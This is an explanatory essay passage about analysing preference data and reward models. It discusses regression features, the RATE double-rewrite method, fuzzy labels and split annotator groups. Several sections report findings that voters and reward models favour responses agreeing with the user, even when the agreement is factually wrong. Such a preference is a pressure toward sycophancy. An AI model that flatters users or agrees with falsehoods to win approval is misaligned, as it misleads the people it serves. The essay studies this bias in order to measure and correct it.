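The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs set aside for testing, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data (around 72%). The 23 features therefore captured most of what the much larger model could use. Each feature changed the probability of a win by no more than about six percentage points, so a response that differed only in having one of the strongest features would win about 56% of the time. With four such features, it would win about 72% of the time.

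Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also helped. Sharma and colleagues checked this by refitting the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time. They also removed features from the list to see how much an unmeasured one might matter. Belief matching remained near the top, although an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. This is reassuring, but removing listed features only shows the possible effect of unmeasured features that resemble them.

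The effects of closely related features can also be hard to separate. Sharma and colleagues listed beliefs the user stated and beliefs the user implied as separate features, but reported only their combined effect because the regression couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The 40 objectives in *Feedback Forensics* include many such groups, for example "has a friendlier tone", "is more polite" and "is more empathetic to the user". Anyone could fit a joint regression to the published labels without paying for new ones, but the weights within such a group might be unstable.

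A feature with a large weight can also combine good and bad reasons for preferring a response. For example, agreeing with a user who is right is usually fine. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisits the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, using a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. This is much less worrying than a general preference for flattery would be.

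The *Feedback Forensics* labels fit that account less well. On Chatbot Arena, kappa is 0.31 for "agrees more with the user" and 0.29 for agreeing "even if factually incorrect", so voters seem to favour agreement about as consistently when it is factually wrong. But this depends on Gemini recognising when agreement is wrong, and factual correctness was its weakest objective in the comparison with people.

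People who prefer a response that repeats a falsehood may not want flattery. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. Five crowd workers without internet access judged each pair of responses, choosing between one that corrected the misconception with an explanation and a persuasive one that agreed with it. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers weren't the users in the prompts, so the false response wasn't flattering them, and many who chose it probably just found it convincing. This problem needs a different remedy from a wish for agreement, such as giving annotators time and tools to check facts.

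### Rewriting one property

A more direct approach is to change one property of a response and see whether the preference changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) applied this to reward models, using GPT-4o to rewrite the responses. Simply comparing each original with its rewrite would also measure the effect of unintended changes, because GPT-4o fixes typos and tidies the formatting as well.

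Their solution is to rewrite twice. For a response $y$ that has the property, they remove it, put it back, and compare the two rewritten versions:

$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

$R$ is the reward, $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ is the rewrite without the property, and the outer $\text{Re}(\cdot, 1)$ restores the property. GPT-4o rewrote both versions, so the usual side effects of its rewriting should cancel.

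Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by estimating how starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter, affected the reward. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these got a reward of −7.6, while GPT-4o's rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, got −5.6. Comparing only these two versions would wrongly attribute the two-point difference to the vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other estimates became increasingly wrong.

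In tests of leading reward models, length, complexity and helpfulness appeared to affect scores much more when Reber and colleagues simply compared responses with and without each property than when they rewrote responses to change it. They conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This would make sense if the models reward the detail that long answers tend to contain. They also found that a reward model designed to correct another model's length bias had improved less than it seemed, and may have started to penalise complexity.

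The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and that they affect the reward independently of the property. Length may well violate the first assumption, because GPT-4o might invent facts when it expands an answer and drop important ones when it shortens it. No objective test can show whether a rewrite changed only what it should, so someone has to read examples and judge. *BiasReducer* (2026) presents a method for correcting reward models that uses a different safeguard for verbosity and emojis, subtracting the effect of a matched control rewrite to separate the property's effect from that of rewriting itself.

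The larger limitation is that these experiments measure what a reward model responds to, which may differ from what people wanted. Applying the method to people would require new votes, since nobody has voted on the rewritten pairs. Collecting them would be expensive for 40 objectives but affordable for one or two important ones. For verbosity, a few hundred votes between a response and a longer version with the same facts would show more about what people want than another 10,000 labels on existing pairs.

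### Objectives without an agreed meaning

We can assume the labels are correct only if a correct label exists. The two people who labelled pairs for Findeis and colleagues agreed little more than chance would predict on when politeness or confidence was relevant. A score for politeness, for example, describes how people's choices relate to what Gemini labels as polite, which may differ from what the developer or the voters consider polite.

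Concision has the same problem. Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4 which response was "more concise and focused", and explained that concise responses use fewer unnecessary words and stay on topic. By that definition, a dense 500-word answer can be more concise than a rambling 200-word one. The *Feedback Forensics* list just has "is more concise", which the human labellers seem to have treated as "shorter". People could easily favour concision in one sense and reject it in the other, so the −0.09 on Chatbot Arena doesn't show that voters like unnecessary words.

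Rewriting has the same difficulty. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" response and asking for one with additional relevant information lead to different rewrites, and so measure different properties. But a developer can at least read the rewrites to see what "helpful" meant in practice. For labels, the equivalent is to put a definition in the prompt and report it with the score.

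### People who want different things

A score near zero can also result from disagreement among voters. If half the voters choose the more polite response 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, the average is 50% and kappa is zero. Politeness has a kappa of 0.01 on Chatbot Arena, which could mean that voters don't care about it or that some prefer more of it and others prefer less.

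The same problem affects reward models. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, show that training a reward model amounts to estimating an annotator's implicit preference distribution, $p^*$, provided that the annotator chooses according to

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(A) + p^*(B)}$$

They warn that this may go wrong when annotators have diverse viewpoints. Suppose one group gives short, medium and long answers weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and an equally large group gives them the same weights in reverse order. By the formula, the first group picks short over medium 91% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so the overall split is almost even. The other two comparisons also come out close to 50%. A reward model trained on all the choices would therefore rate the three lengths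 about equally, giving medium answers a weight of about a third, although both groups give them only 0.09.

Detecting such a split requires several choices from each person. With 50 relevant pairs per person, someone who chooses at random will usually have a kappa between −0.28 and 0.28, so one group near 0.6 and another near −0.6 would be obvious. Movva and colleagues estimated separate weights for each annotator in Community Alignment, and a few examples per person were enough to improve predictions of that person's other choices. They suggest personalising only selected features, so that a user who prefers paragraphs to bullet points can get paragraphs without also getting answers that confirm their political views.
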